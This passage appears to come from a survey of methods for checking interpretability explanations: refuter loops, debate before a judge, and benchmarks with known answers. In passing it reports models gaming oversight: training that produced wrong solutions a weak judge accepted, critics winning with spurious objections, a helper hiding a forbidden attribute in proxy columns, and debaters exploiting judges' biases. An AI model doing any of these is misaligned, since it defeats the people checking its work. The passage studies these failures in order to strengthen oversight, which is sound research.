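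Suppose an explanation makes three true claims about the text, five false ones, and two uncheckable claims about what the model suspects. Its accuracy on checkable claims is 3/8. If training replaces the five false claims with more claims about what the model suspects, accuracy rises to 3/3, but seven of the ten claims are now uncheckable. Bazzani and Mossing's scoring guide partly guards against this by assigning the lowest score to explanations that are mostly uncheckable.

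Their hint test gives some idea of what happens to claims that go beyond the text. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions in which a mark pointed to a wrong option, and a judge used the NLA's explanation to decide whether the mark had caused the mistake. The researchers knew whether it had because they had also run each question without the mark. Their improved NLA, which combined the accuracy reward with richer inputs, did better on most tests but not on this one. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark, in which case no reward on the explanations could help.

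Lek and colleagues change the reconstruction task without adding truth to the reward. Their reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the explanation to remove the noise, so a statement like "it is horizontal" now earns some reward. With this change, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus.

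Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on. The reward rose only because the verbalizer merged and rearranged sentences in ways that suited the scoring. Dingeto instead trains the model under study so that a linear probe can read chosen facts from its activations. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, an independently trained probe then rated a true claim about those facts above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. The probe remained accurate when an adversary edited false explanations to improve their reconstruction score. However, this training needs the correct answer for every fact it covers, and nobody has correct answers for whether a model suspects it is being tested.

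## Proposer and refuter models

A counterexample to an explanation doesn't provide a better one, and any replacement needs testing too. Several recent systems use language models in a loop to propose explanations and try to refute them. A model proposes several explanations of a feature and derives a prediction from each, usually that the feature will be active or inactive on a particular text. The system runs the text through the target model, measures the activation, and then keeps, revises or drops the explanation. The refuter in these systems runs experiments rather than arguing before a judge, as a debater would. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes simulation scoring as part of such a loop, in which the system rejects a low-scoring explanation and starts a new investigation.

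### What makes the loop a hard test

In the earlier example, a neuron that is active on "2000" was wrongly labeled "2000 and 2001". Whether a loop finds this mistake depends first on which model writes the test texts. A proposer that has read ten passages containing "2000" will probably write another one, while a model that sees only the label will use both years. Seeing the proposer's evidence can also help a refuter, because it can detect that none of the ten passages contains "2001".

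A refuter has an incentive to try "2001" if it is rewarded for finding errors, but to avoid it if it is rewarded when the label passes. The stopping rule can also make the test too lenient or too strict. If the loop accepts a label after one success, this label has an even chance of being accepted on the first text, but if it rejects a label after one failure, almost every label will soon be rejected. The last test needs new texts, because the score on those that guided the revisions will be too high.

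### Testing with texts that should activate the feature

SAGE, the system that corrected the "n't" label, divides the work among four roles, all played by GPT-5. An explainer writes four hypotheses from the ten texts that most strongly activate the feature. A designer writes a text to test each hypothesis, an analyzer interprets the resulting activations, and a reviewer chooses one of four outcomes:

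- Accept the hypothesis if the text activates the feature strongly, as predicted.
- Reject it if repeated tests fail.
- Refine it if the result matches only in part, and write a new text for the new version.
- "Refute" it if the result contradicts the prediction.

The last of these names is misleading, because after this outcome the system keeps the hypothesis and tests it on a different text. That is reasonable when the first text was the problem, but it also gives a wrong label another chance to pass. If one strong activation is enough for acceptance and each text mentions one of the two years at random, the label "2000 and 2001" passes within three attempts 87.5% of the time.

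The prompts make the procedure somewhat stricter by requiring at least one hypothesis about what should *not* activate the feature, and the reviewer checks that each hypothesis has had two or three tests. For a feature that detects locks in program code, SAGE tried "He turned the lock on the door", and the feature did not activate. This ruled out the rival explanation that the feature responds to the word "lock".

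Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-step method on ten features from each of four layers in three models. SAGE's largest relative gain was at layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b, where generative accuracy rose from 0.12 to 0.67. Predictive accuracy there rose from 0.52 to 0.68. Averaged over all twelve layers, generative accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.59 and predictive accuracy from 0.64 to 0.71. With only ten features per layer, one feature going from always failing to always passing moves the layer's average by 0.1, so the smaller differences mean little.

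Generative accuracy again measures how often texts written from the explanation activate the feature. SAGE revises its explanations using much the same test, so a large gain on this measure is expected. The test also can't detect a label that is too narrow. Predictive accuracy can detect such labels because it is a simulation score on held-out texts with high, medium and low activation. Its smaller gain is therefore the better guide to how much the explanations improved overall.

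Starting with more hypotheses improved predictive accuracy only slightly, from 0.648 with five to 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with fifteen. Four or five guesses from the same ten texts may already include most of what those texts suggest.

To avoid mainly confirming explanations, tests should require predictions both of when a feature will activate and of when it won't. For each explanation, the refuter should write near misses that it predicts won't activate the feature, and search ordinary text for activations that the explanation doesn't cover. The record should include every failed prediction, even when a later text succeeds.

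### Does a revised label beat the first one?

InterpAgent does require both kinds of prediction. The system, described in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that shouldn't. It scores each explanation on seven metrics, including versions of detection and fuzzing, a language model's overall rating, and the difference in activation between the two sets of texts. It then ranks the candidates on each metric, averages the ranks, and revises the explanation based on its weakest results.

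The main experiment compared a one-step label with revisions by the same model. A revised label ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that refinement consistently outperforms the one-step label. But the appendix shows that each comparison included five labels, the one-step label and four revisions. The table gives the percentage of features for which each ranked first.

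| Model | Layer | Features | First label | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 17 | 60 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 200 | 20.5 | 24.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 100 | 21.0 | 27.0 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17 | 100 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 | 1,500 | 39.1 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 18.1 |

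If all five labels were equally good and their scores varied independently, each would win 20% of the time, so one of the revisions would win the other 80%. By chance, the first label would win about 60 of Gemini's 300 features and 12 of Claude's 60. It won 62 and 10, and neither result differs from chance by more than sampling error. With GPT-4o mini, the first label won nearly twice as often as expected by chance.

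The 20% figure is only a lower bound, though, because revisions of the same label tend to resemble each other. If the four revisions were identical, they would count as one entrant, and an equally good first label would win half the time. The right benchmark is between 20% and 50%, depending on how similar the revisions are. The Gemini and Claude results are therefore consistent with a real improvement, but they don't demonstrate one. Comparing only the first label with the last revision, on new texts, would have a clear benchmark of 50%.

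One case study does show an improvement. A feature was labeled "expressions related to knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting", but there was no gap in activation between texts based on that label and their controls. All four revisions added that the texts are in informal French, and the winning revision produced a gap of 2.53 standard deviations. But every revision also kept "technology" from the first label. The feature might respond to informal French on any subject, and a few informal French sentences about cooking would test this.

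The same case shows how noisy the ranking can be. The third revision also describes informal French about technology and troubleshooting, in almost the same words as the winner, yet its gap was −0.72. The gap depends on the test texts, not on the label's wording, so the two labels must have had different test texts. Scoring every candidate on the same pool of texts would remove this source of noise.

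One of the seven metrics, a version of fuzzing, also rewards the wrong answer. In ordinary fuzzing, a scorer should reject randomly marked tokens. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando instead mark one or two random tokens in an activating text, ask whether, according to the label, those tokens caused the activation, and count each "yes" in the label's favour. A label as vague as "English text" would score very well. In the French case, the winning label scored 0.75 on this metric and the other candidates scored 0. Without this metric, the top two labels would have tied.

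The loop needs 13 model calls per feature instead of one and costs 34 times as much. With GPT-4o mini, that is still only about 0.6 cents per feature, which leaves money for a separate final test.

### Selecting on the score that is reported

NeuronScope, from Liu and colleagues, searches over explanations. One agent drafts an explanation from the texts that most activate a neuron, another splits it into single conditions, and a third groups similar conditions into separate meanings. For each meaning, a refiner then reads the earlier explanations with their scores and writes eight new candidates. The system keeps the candidate with the highest simulation score and repeats the process for up to five rounds. No agent writes texts meant to refute an explanation.

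The experiments covered 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. Refinement raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer tested. In layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it rose from 0.453 to 0.508.

Selection alone could produce gains of this size. Five rounds of eight candidates give up to 40 explanations. If 40 explanations are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the highest score will exceed the mean by about 2.16σ on average. With σ = 0.03, that is a gain of 0.065 without any improvement in the explanations. Liu and colleagues keep the texts used for scoring separate from those used for drafting, but they describe only one validation set and no further set for the final score. The steady rise over successive rounds doesn't show that the explanations improved, because the best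 score so far can never fall.

A final score on fresh texts would show how much of the gain is real by removing the part due to luck. A different kind of test would be better still, because a simulator that misreads a certain phrase will misread it on new texts too, and 40 attempts give the refiner a good chance of finding that phrase.

Splitting a neuron's meanings can also make the whole set of explanations broader than the original label. For one neuron, NeuronScope replaced a label about specific American university towns with three explanations: one for the token "Rolla", one for towns linked to notable institutions, and one for "any towns, cities, or populated places worldwide". The last covers almost everything in the other two, so if it is wrong, the set is too broad. An easy test would be to check whether the neuron activates on sentences about Osaka and Lyon.

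### Agents scored on texts they have not seen

In *SAESCIENTIST-BENCH*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) reverse the task by naming a concept, such as Portuguese text, and asking an agent to find the feature that best represents it among 131,072 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The agent writes its own texts, compares the activations of candidate features and submits one. The evaluator then measures that feature on texts the agent never saw, including hard negatives such as English sentences about Portuguese.

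Ten agents each attempted 20 tasks three times. Selectivity measures how well activations separate texts about the concept from the controls. The best agent scored 92.91 out of 100 on selectivity, and reference features chosen by experts scored 98.92. A score of 92.91 means roughly that, 96% of the time, a random text about the concept activates the feature more than a random control does. Steering measures how far amplifying the feature moves the model's output towards the concept. The best agent scored 31.47 on steering, and the reference features scored 57.75. Some of the reference features are public steering presets on Neuronpedia, presumably included there because they steer well, so the steering gap may overstate how far agents lag behind a human searching from scratch.

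The agents often designed good experiments. Looking for a "cat" feature, Claude Opus 5 found one that activated at 32.92 on sentences about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer", which gave 44.00, and "Catalytic converter", which gave 24.54. It correctly concluded that the feature detects the letters "cat" and rejected the feature.

In other cases, the experiment was sound but the agent drew the wrong conclusion. For the Portuguese task, Opus 5 wrote the same sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The feature it chose had activations of 3.81 on the Portuguese version and 4.50 on the English one, but Opus 5 submitted it anyway. GLM-5.2, looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, measured an activation of 70.25 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, and dismissed the result as negligible. A refuter's decisive counterexample is of little use if the model reading the results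 can dismiss it. A fixed rule, such as requiring that no control activate the feature more strongly than a typical positive text does, would have rejected both features.

Some features that had looked good in the agents' own tests also failed on the held-out texts. The Portuguese features submitted by Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna did not activate on an ordinary Portuguese passage about rain but did activate on an English warranty statement. The agents had compared an average of 14 to 52 candidate features per task on 51 to 88 texts, so some candidates were likely to pass by chance.

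### Making the refuter independent

A second model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a refuter has a 60% chance of noticing a certain flaw in a label. Three independent refuters would all miss it 6.4% of the time (0.4³), while three that always succeed or fail together would miss it 40% of the time, the same as one. SAGE uses GPT-5 in every role, and InterpAgent by default uses the same model as explainer and critic.

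Using a proposer and a judge from different companies helps only if they don't share the relevant knowledge, because two models trained on the same paper can agree on its mistakes. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 explain the parts of known circuits (groups of model components that perform a task together) and had GPT-5 judge whether its explanations matched the published ones. For one well-known circuit, Claude could list the components and their roles without any experiments, and GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorized the paper. Claude didn't rely on memory alone, since its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced most of the experimental results with noise.

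Such mistakes occur. One published analysis describes a component of Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but Claude's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. A test that rewarded agreement with the published description would have counted the better answer as an error.

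Part of the remedy is to show the refuter only the label at first, so that it doesn't adopt the proposer's reading of the examples. The refuter can see those examples in a second round, when they may suggest what the label leaves out. Texts found by searching a large corpus for strong activations also help, because no model has to think of them. For features without a published description, neither model can rely on remembering the answer.

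The refuter's incentives are a harder problem. As of December 2026, no published interpretability system appears to reward a separate refuter for successful refutation. The critics in SAGE and InterpAgent follow prompts and are not rewarded for finding errors. *SAEExplainer* uses a reward, but for the explainer. The refuter that attacked "reasoning" features came closest because it had a quota of counterexamples, but the quota only determined when it stopped.

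A refuter rewarded for refutations could get the reward with texts that only arguably fit the label, as with the supposedly non-reasoning passage about checking tyre pressure. A third model would have to judge whether each text fits the label before anyone measures the activation, and the refuter should get no reward for texts that don't fit.

It is also unclear how much a better refuter would improve the explanations. In Haklay and colleagues' comparison, Claude did about as well when it designed its own experiments, using an average of 14 tool calls per component, as when it explained a fixed set of results in one step. Evidence from outside interpretability is similar. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) put agents in a simulated world whose rules contradict a theory they have just learned. One version of the agents kept rival accounts and chose tests that could refute them.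 The number of episodes with no interventions fell from 18 of 39 to 5 of 39, but the agents made only 0.26 more of the 18 possible discoveries on average, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Even without this aid, agents often rejected the old theory's central assumption, but none proposed the hidden entity that the correct theory needs.

The same thing could easily happen with features. If a feature is explained as activating on "n't", one sentence containing "won't" is enough to show that it doesn't activate there. Someone still has to think of the alternative explanation, that it activates on the final 't after "can".

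### A stopping rule that controls false refutations

A refuter with no fixed stopping point can refute even a good label by testing until it gets a refutation by chance, as in the earlier calculation for the "reasoning" features. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) points to a possible solution, POPPER, a 2025 system that tests scientific hypotheses with a sequence of experiments and combines their results as e-values.

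An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The tester multiplies the e-values of successive tests. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the product reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however many tests are run.

For a feature label, the hypothesis could be that the feature is active on at least 90% of the texts the label covers. The tester starts at 1, multiplies by 5 for each silent text and by 5/9 for each active one. At exactly 90%, the average factor is

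0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 1,

and at higher precision it is below 1. Two silent texts in a row bring the product to 25, which is enough to reject the label. A label that is right only half the time has a 53% chance of failing within the first five texts, while one that is right at least 90% of the time has at most a 5% chance of ever failing.

The guarantee assumes that each text is drawn independently from a fixed distribution over the texts the label covers. If the refuter finds the label's weak spots and targets them, silent texts will make up more than 10% of the sample even when the label meets the standard. A tester can use an aggressive refuter to find the weak spots, then run the sequential test on a separate, representative sample to measure how much they matter.

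### Labels that retreat into exceptions

A proposer can keep a refuted label by adding each counterexample to it as an exception. SAGE's explanation for one Qwen3-4b feature lists "Darmstadt", "hamstring" in the singular and the surname "Armstrong", then excludes other cities ending in "-stadt", plurals, and near misses such as "Amsterdam" and "hamster". Every part of the explanation may be true of the texts SAGE tried, but it reads like a record of those tests and gives little idea of how the feature will respond to other texts.

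A simpler rule would be "words containing 'mstr' or 'msta'", which accounts for all three positive examples and for the feature's inactivity on "Amsterdam" and "hamster". It may already be false, because it conflicts with the excluded plural, "hamstrings". Testing the feature on "filmstrip" would still be informative, because the rule predicts activity there, whereas the list makes no clear prediction.

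When two dissimilar explanations do about equally well, InterpAgent reports that the feature has several meanings. That may be correct, but a tie can also mean that the tests were too weak to separate a right explanation from a wrong one. For one feature, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" ranked close together overall. Yet the gap in activation was 13.07 standard deviations for the first and 0.99 for the second, and the second gap could easily be due to chance. Testing the feature on texts about medical research that contain no code or equations would show whether it has both meanings.

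To prevent such retreats, a loop can accept a revision only if it makes at least one new prediction and that prediction holds on a new text. For example, SAGE added the exception "not 'Amnesty International'" to its label for a feature that responds to the word "amnesty". The exception could pass if it became "not when the word is part of a name" and the feature also did not activate on other organisations' names containing the word. If an exception covers only the text that prompted it, the counterexample should still count against the label.

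## Debate before a judge

In a debate, two models argue for competing answers, and a judge who is usually less capable than either picks a winner. The refuters in the last section also looked for evidence against an explanation, but they had no opponent to answer them and nobody to convince.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for questions that people can't judge unaided. The debate is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

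The full case for an answer is a huge tree of arguments and replies, but a debate follows only one path through it, chosen by the two sides. Similarly, a novice who can't evaluate a move in the board game Go can still see who won a game between experts. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who checks a single proposed answer can settle only problems in NP, which is thought to be a much smaller class.

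Their one experiment used handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, and the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the six pixels they revealed. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% if the liar could wait to see which wrong digit the judge might believe.

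### A protocol for features

Suppose debater A defends the label "negative contractions using n't", and debater B says that the feature responds only to the final 't in "can't". A debate could run as follows:

1. **Opening claims.** Each debater states a label, the activation that counts as active, the kinds of text the label covers, and whether it holds always or only at some stated rate.
2. **Named inputs.** Each debater proposes a few texts, and both predict the result. Before anyone runs the model, the judge decides whether each text fits each label.
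3. **Runs.** The judge runs the target model on the texts, up to a fixed budget.
4. **Verdict.** The judge compares the results with the predictions and picks a winner.

A text is useful as a test when the debaters disagree about it. Both predict activity on "can't", so testing it would not help the judge decide between them. If A claims that the feature is active on *every* such contraction, a single run showing no activity on "won't" refutes the claim.

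A might claim instead that the label has a precision of 90%, while B says 60%. One silent text no longer decides the matter, because both debaters expect some. The judge needs a random sample of texts that fit the label. With 20 texts, the judge could side with A if at least 16 activate the feature. If X is the number that do and p is the true precision, the chances of a wrong verdict are

P(X ≤ 15 | p = 0.9) ≈ 0.043 and P(X ≥ 16 | p = 0.6) ≈ 0.051.

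Getting both error rates below 5% takes 24 texts and a threshold of 19. Telling 90% from 80% would take about 130 texts. The judge should draw the sample from a source that both debaters accepted beforehand, since either could pick texts that favour its side.

Running the model on many texts takes little time, but a person needs much longer to decide whether they fit a label. Irving and colleagues describe a way of checking a large count that could help here. Suppose A claims that, in a fixed list of 1,024 texts, 540 both fit the label and activate the feature. If B disagrees, A gives a separate count for each half of the list, and B picks a half whose count it disputes. Repeating this on the chosen half leaves one text after ten steps, and the judge has to read only that text. But a single borderline text can then decide the debate, so the method suits a label about spelling better than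 one about a theme.

### The nearest work on explanations

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run a two-sided debate over what a feature or an activation represents.

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed an adversarial check that comes close to debate before a judge. It accompanies *causal scrubbing*, a method for testing hypotheses about a network's internals. The method swaps activations that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is true, and measures whether the network still performs as well. A wrong hypothesis can pass if the swaps improve performance on some inputs and worsen it on others. For example, if the network's loss rises by 0.2 on half of the inputs and falls by 0.2 on the rest, the average doesn't change.

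In the adversarial check, an opponent may add details to the hypothesis, and the original fails if an addition changes the result considerably. In this example, the opponent could add details that restore normal activations on the half that improved, which would leave only the harm and raise the average loss by 0.1. The check has two sides and concerns the network's internals, but a measurement decides the outcome instead of a judge.

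*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) also concerns internals, but it uses a single agent, with no opponent, to propose and test explanations for the components of 84 small circuits. With strong models, the first hypotheses usually fitted the observations, and failures more often came later, from incomplete test plans, coding errors or unresolved questions. An opponent might help, since it could point out a missing test.

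In *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, Kori, Rago and Toni (2025) have two agents argue using visual features learned from a classifier's internal activations. One agent argues for the class the classifier chose, and the other for the class it ranked second. The agents use the features as evidence about the class and do not dispute what the features mean.

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studies pieces of the input instead of internals. A helper called Merlin shows a classifier called Arthur a small piece of the input that should reveal its class. Without an opponent, the two can develop a code, much as a verbalizer and reconstructor could use "Paris" to mean Lyon. To prevent this, the paper adds a deceiver called Morgana, who also sends pieces. Arthur doesn't know who sent a piece and may answer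 "Don't know".

In one experiment, the researchers trained Arthur to accept only men and penalised Merlin for showing the sex column. Without Morgana, Merlin signalled sex through education or working hours. With Morgana, Merlin went back to showing the sex column, and Arthur's accuracy fell to 45% under a heavier penalty.

Wäldchen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how informative Merlin's pieces are. Let q be the chance that another input containing the same piece belongs to the same class. If the two classes are equally common,

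q ≥ 1 − ε_c − kε_s / (1 − ε_c + kε_s),

where ε_c is Arthur's error rate with Merlin and ε_s is the rate at which Morgana fools him. The factor k grows if Morgana is worse than Merlin at finding persuasive pieces, or if the data contain certain lopsided correlations. With both error rates at 5%, the bound is 0.90 for k = 1 but only 0.71 for k = 6. A weak opponent's failure to fool the judge therefore guarantees little, and the same presumably holds for a weak refuter of a feature's label.

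### Debate on other questions

Experiments from 2023 and 2024 mostly compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debate helped when the questions were about a passage that only the debaters could read, but brought little or no gain when the judge could see everything. Consultancy was also a weak baseline, because those studies often made the consultant defend a wrong answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that many human judges went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

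Elasky and colleagues used a fairer comparison. A model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution, and a critic could agree or disagree. The weaker judge saw the problem and the solution. The table gives the change in macro-F1 (the average of the judge's F1 scores on correct and incorrect solutions) when the critic took part. The last column gives the share of sampled correct verdicts in which the judge had independently checked the solution.

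| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, without and with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The whole gain came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

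Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on unfamiliar science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while a single adviser left accuracy at about 50%. But the debate group started lower and finished only 9 points ahead of the adviser group. With roughly a hundred judges per experiment, that gap could be due to chance. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant.

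Debate can also supply the reward in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. In a similar experiment that Kenton and colleagues describe, accuracy also rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

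### When the judge can run the model

In most of these experiments, the judge had to decide whom to believe. In a debate about a feature, running the model can show whether "won't" activates it, however well either side argues. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, a 2026 study, gives some idea of the difference this makes, although it is about cleaning data. One model wrote a cleaning procedure and revised it in response to a critic. A critic that only wrote text lowered the score by 7.0 points, largely because the first model accepted 95.3% of its comments. A critic that could run code raised the score by only 0.3 points.

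Committing to a claim first should help as much with features as it did with digits. If one critique is generally enough, a feature debate should also use its budget for runs, with little or no rebuttal. The critic would still need to know something the judge doesn't, mainly which inputs to try. The advantage debate has when the passage is hidden from the judge probably doesn't carry over, since the judge can read every test text.

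Experiments cannot settle every dispute. The judge still has to decide whether a text fits a label and whether a weak activation matters. If the claim is that a model privately suspects it is being tested, there may be no decisive experiment, and the debate again depends on argument.

### How debaters can win without being right

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches to exploit early impressions, logical fallacies, jargon or length. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards that side, whether or not it was right. They kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six language models, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

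Length was also a problem in Kenton and colleagues' early runs, where the critic won almost every debate by writing more. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but also cut some useful detail. The debater prompt in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) gives top priority to tests that would overturn the result. A feature debate could go further by using the debaters' prose only to propose tests and calculating the verdict from failed predictions alone.

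A debater can mislead the judge about another question even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show in a mathematical model that a debater can win while its choice among acceptable statements reveals information about an unrelated question, and that the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for small biases that persist across rounds. In a debate about a feature, B could refute A's label with true counterexamples chosen to make B's own wrong label look right, so the judge should test B's label separately before adopting it.

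**Arguments too long to check.** Suppose A explains a behaviour through a chain of 200 features, and B can tell that the conclusion is wrong but not which link fails. If B has to name the faulty link, A wins. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a manageable number of steps, even against an opponent with far more computing power. In the version that Holland and colleagues reproduce, A states a probability at each step and B may challenge one of them. The judge then takes

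r = 192d² log 100, with d = ⌈150K⌉,

fresh samples of that step, and A loses if the stated probability is off by at least 1/(4d). K limits how much small errors at single steps can change the final result. Even for K = 1 this is about 20 million samples (with natural logarithms), so the protocol matters more as a proof than as a recipe.

A later protocol, prover–estimator debate, is aimed at arguments whose flaw is hard to find. In interpretability, a simpler solution is also to let B win by showing that the chain's final prediction fails when the judge runs the model.

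A losing debater can reinterpret a vaguely worded label until it agrees with its opponent's. Carro and colleagues required each debater's arguments to stay consistent with a broader position, so that the two couldn't say the same thing in different words. In a debate about a feature, the list of covered texts in the opening claim serves the same purpose. If "won't" is on A's list, A can't later say that the label meant only "can't".

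**Shared blind spots.** Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both debaters so that they are equally strong. But if that model never generates "2001", neither side will test it. Adding judges doesn't necessarily help. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that errors in repeated votes by the same model had correlations of about 0.95 for Qwen3 models and 0.7 for MiniMax models. Five votes with correlation ρ are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4ρ) independent votes, which is about 1.0 for Qwen3 and 1.3 for MiniMax. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. Human panels may be more useful, since weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% in Carro and colleagues' experiment.

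A more direct remedy is for the judge to use inputs that neither debater chose. The judge's random sample would expose a common error. For rarer errors, the judge can get inputs from corpus searches and from a different model that sees only the labels, as a refuter does.

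## Checking the tests against known answers

Debate, like every other procedure described so far, can pass a wrong explanation or fail a right one. Nobody knows which explanations of ordinary features are right, so researchers can count these mistakes only by using features they built themselves, correct explanations they made wrong on purpose, or cases where they know there is nothing to explain.

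How far to trust a pass depends on the test's two error rates and on the share of labels that are wrong. Suppose a test passes 20% of wrong labels and 90% of right ones. If half of all labels are wrong, then 0.10/(0.10 + 0.45), or 18%, of the labels that pass are wrong. If 80% of all labels are wrong, the figure is 47%. A tester needs to see the test reject about 60 wrong labels without passing any to be 95% confident that it passes fewer than 5% of them.

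### Functions and networks with a known rule

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of more than 2,000 small functions that resemble parts of a network. One returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America, and another reverses a word and then replaces a letter. An agent chooses inputs, sees only the outputs and describes the function. The best agent, built on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. This 2023 result is weak evidence about current agents. The benchmark also revealed a problem with scoring.

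For functions on words, the agent wrote both a description and a program. The programs exactly reproduced 23% of the functions, while the descriptions succeeded 82% of the time on a more lenient test. In that test, a model reads the description and chooses the matching input and output from three pairs, two of which come from other functions. If the real function turns "apple" into "elppb", the description "reverses the word" is incomplete, but it would still lead the model to choose the right pair over one with the output "APPLE". Some of the gap probably comes from correct descriptions with faulty programs. But only two of the ten test items for the capitals function involve its exception, so a description that omits South America could still score 0.8. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test is probably lenient for the same reason.

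Newer benchmarks build a known structure into a network. The 84 circuits in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* began as short programs, which a compiler turned into transformers. The final networks have roughly natural weights and activations but keep the programs' structure, so 163 components have a known role. The variety of tasks also makes it less likely that an agent will remember the answers from published papers, which happened in Haklay and colleagues' study.

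*AuditBench* (2026) implants behaviours instead of components in language models. The models don't readily reveal these behaviours when asked, and the benchmark compares how well auditing tools, including SAEs and activation oracles, help to uncover them. Success shows that a tool led to the right behaviour, but not that each explanation along the way was correct. Implanting a behaviour can also make a model's activations unnatural, and a tool may then find the behaviour more easily than it would find a natural one. *How to train your model organism* (2026) lists six earlier studies that all measured how often the implanted behaviour appeared, but only one fully reported whether the activations still looked natural.

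For SAEs, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from known feature directions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used 16,384 such features to check common measures of SAE quality. One measure, which tests how well an SAE removes spurious correlations, was negatively correlated with true quality at some settings. Chanin could not check scores for written explanations, because the artificial features have no meaning in words. He also could not check RAVEL, a test that edits facts by intervening on features, because it needs a real language model.

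Chanin could still check how noisy those two are and how well they tell SAEs apart. One of RAVEL's scores differed by more than chance would explain among four similar variants of one SAE design, but the explanation score did not. Five runs of the explanation score on the same SAE averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so a difference of more than 0.016 between two SAEs is probably not due to chance. This is compatible with the poor reliability of single features' scores described earlier.

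### Labels spoiled on purpose

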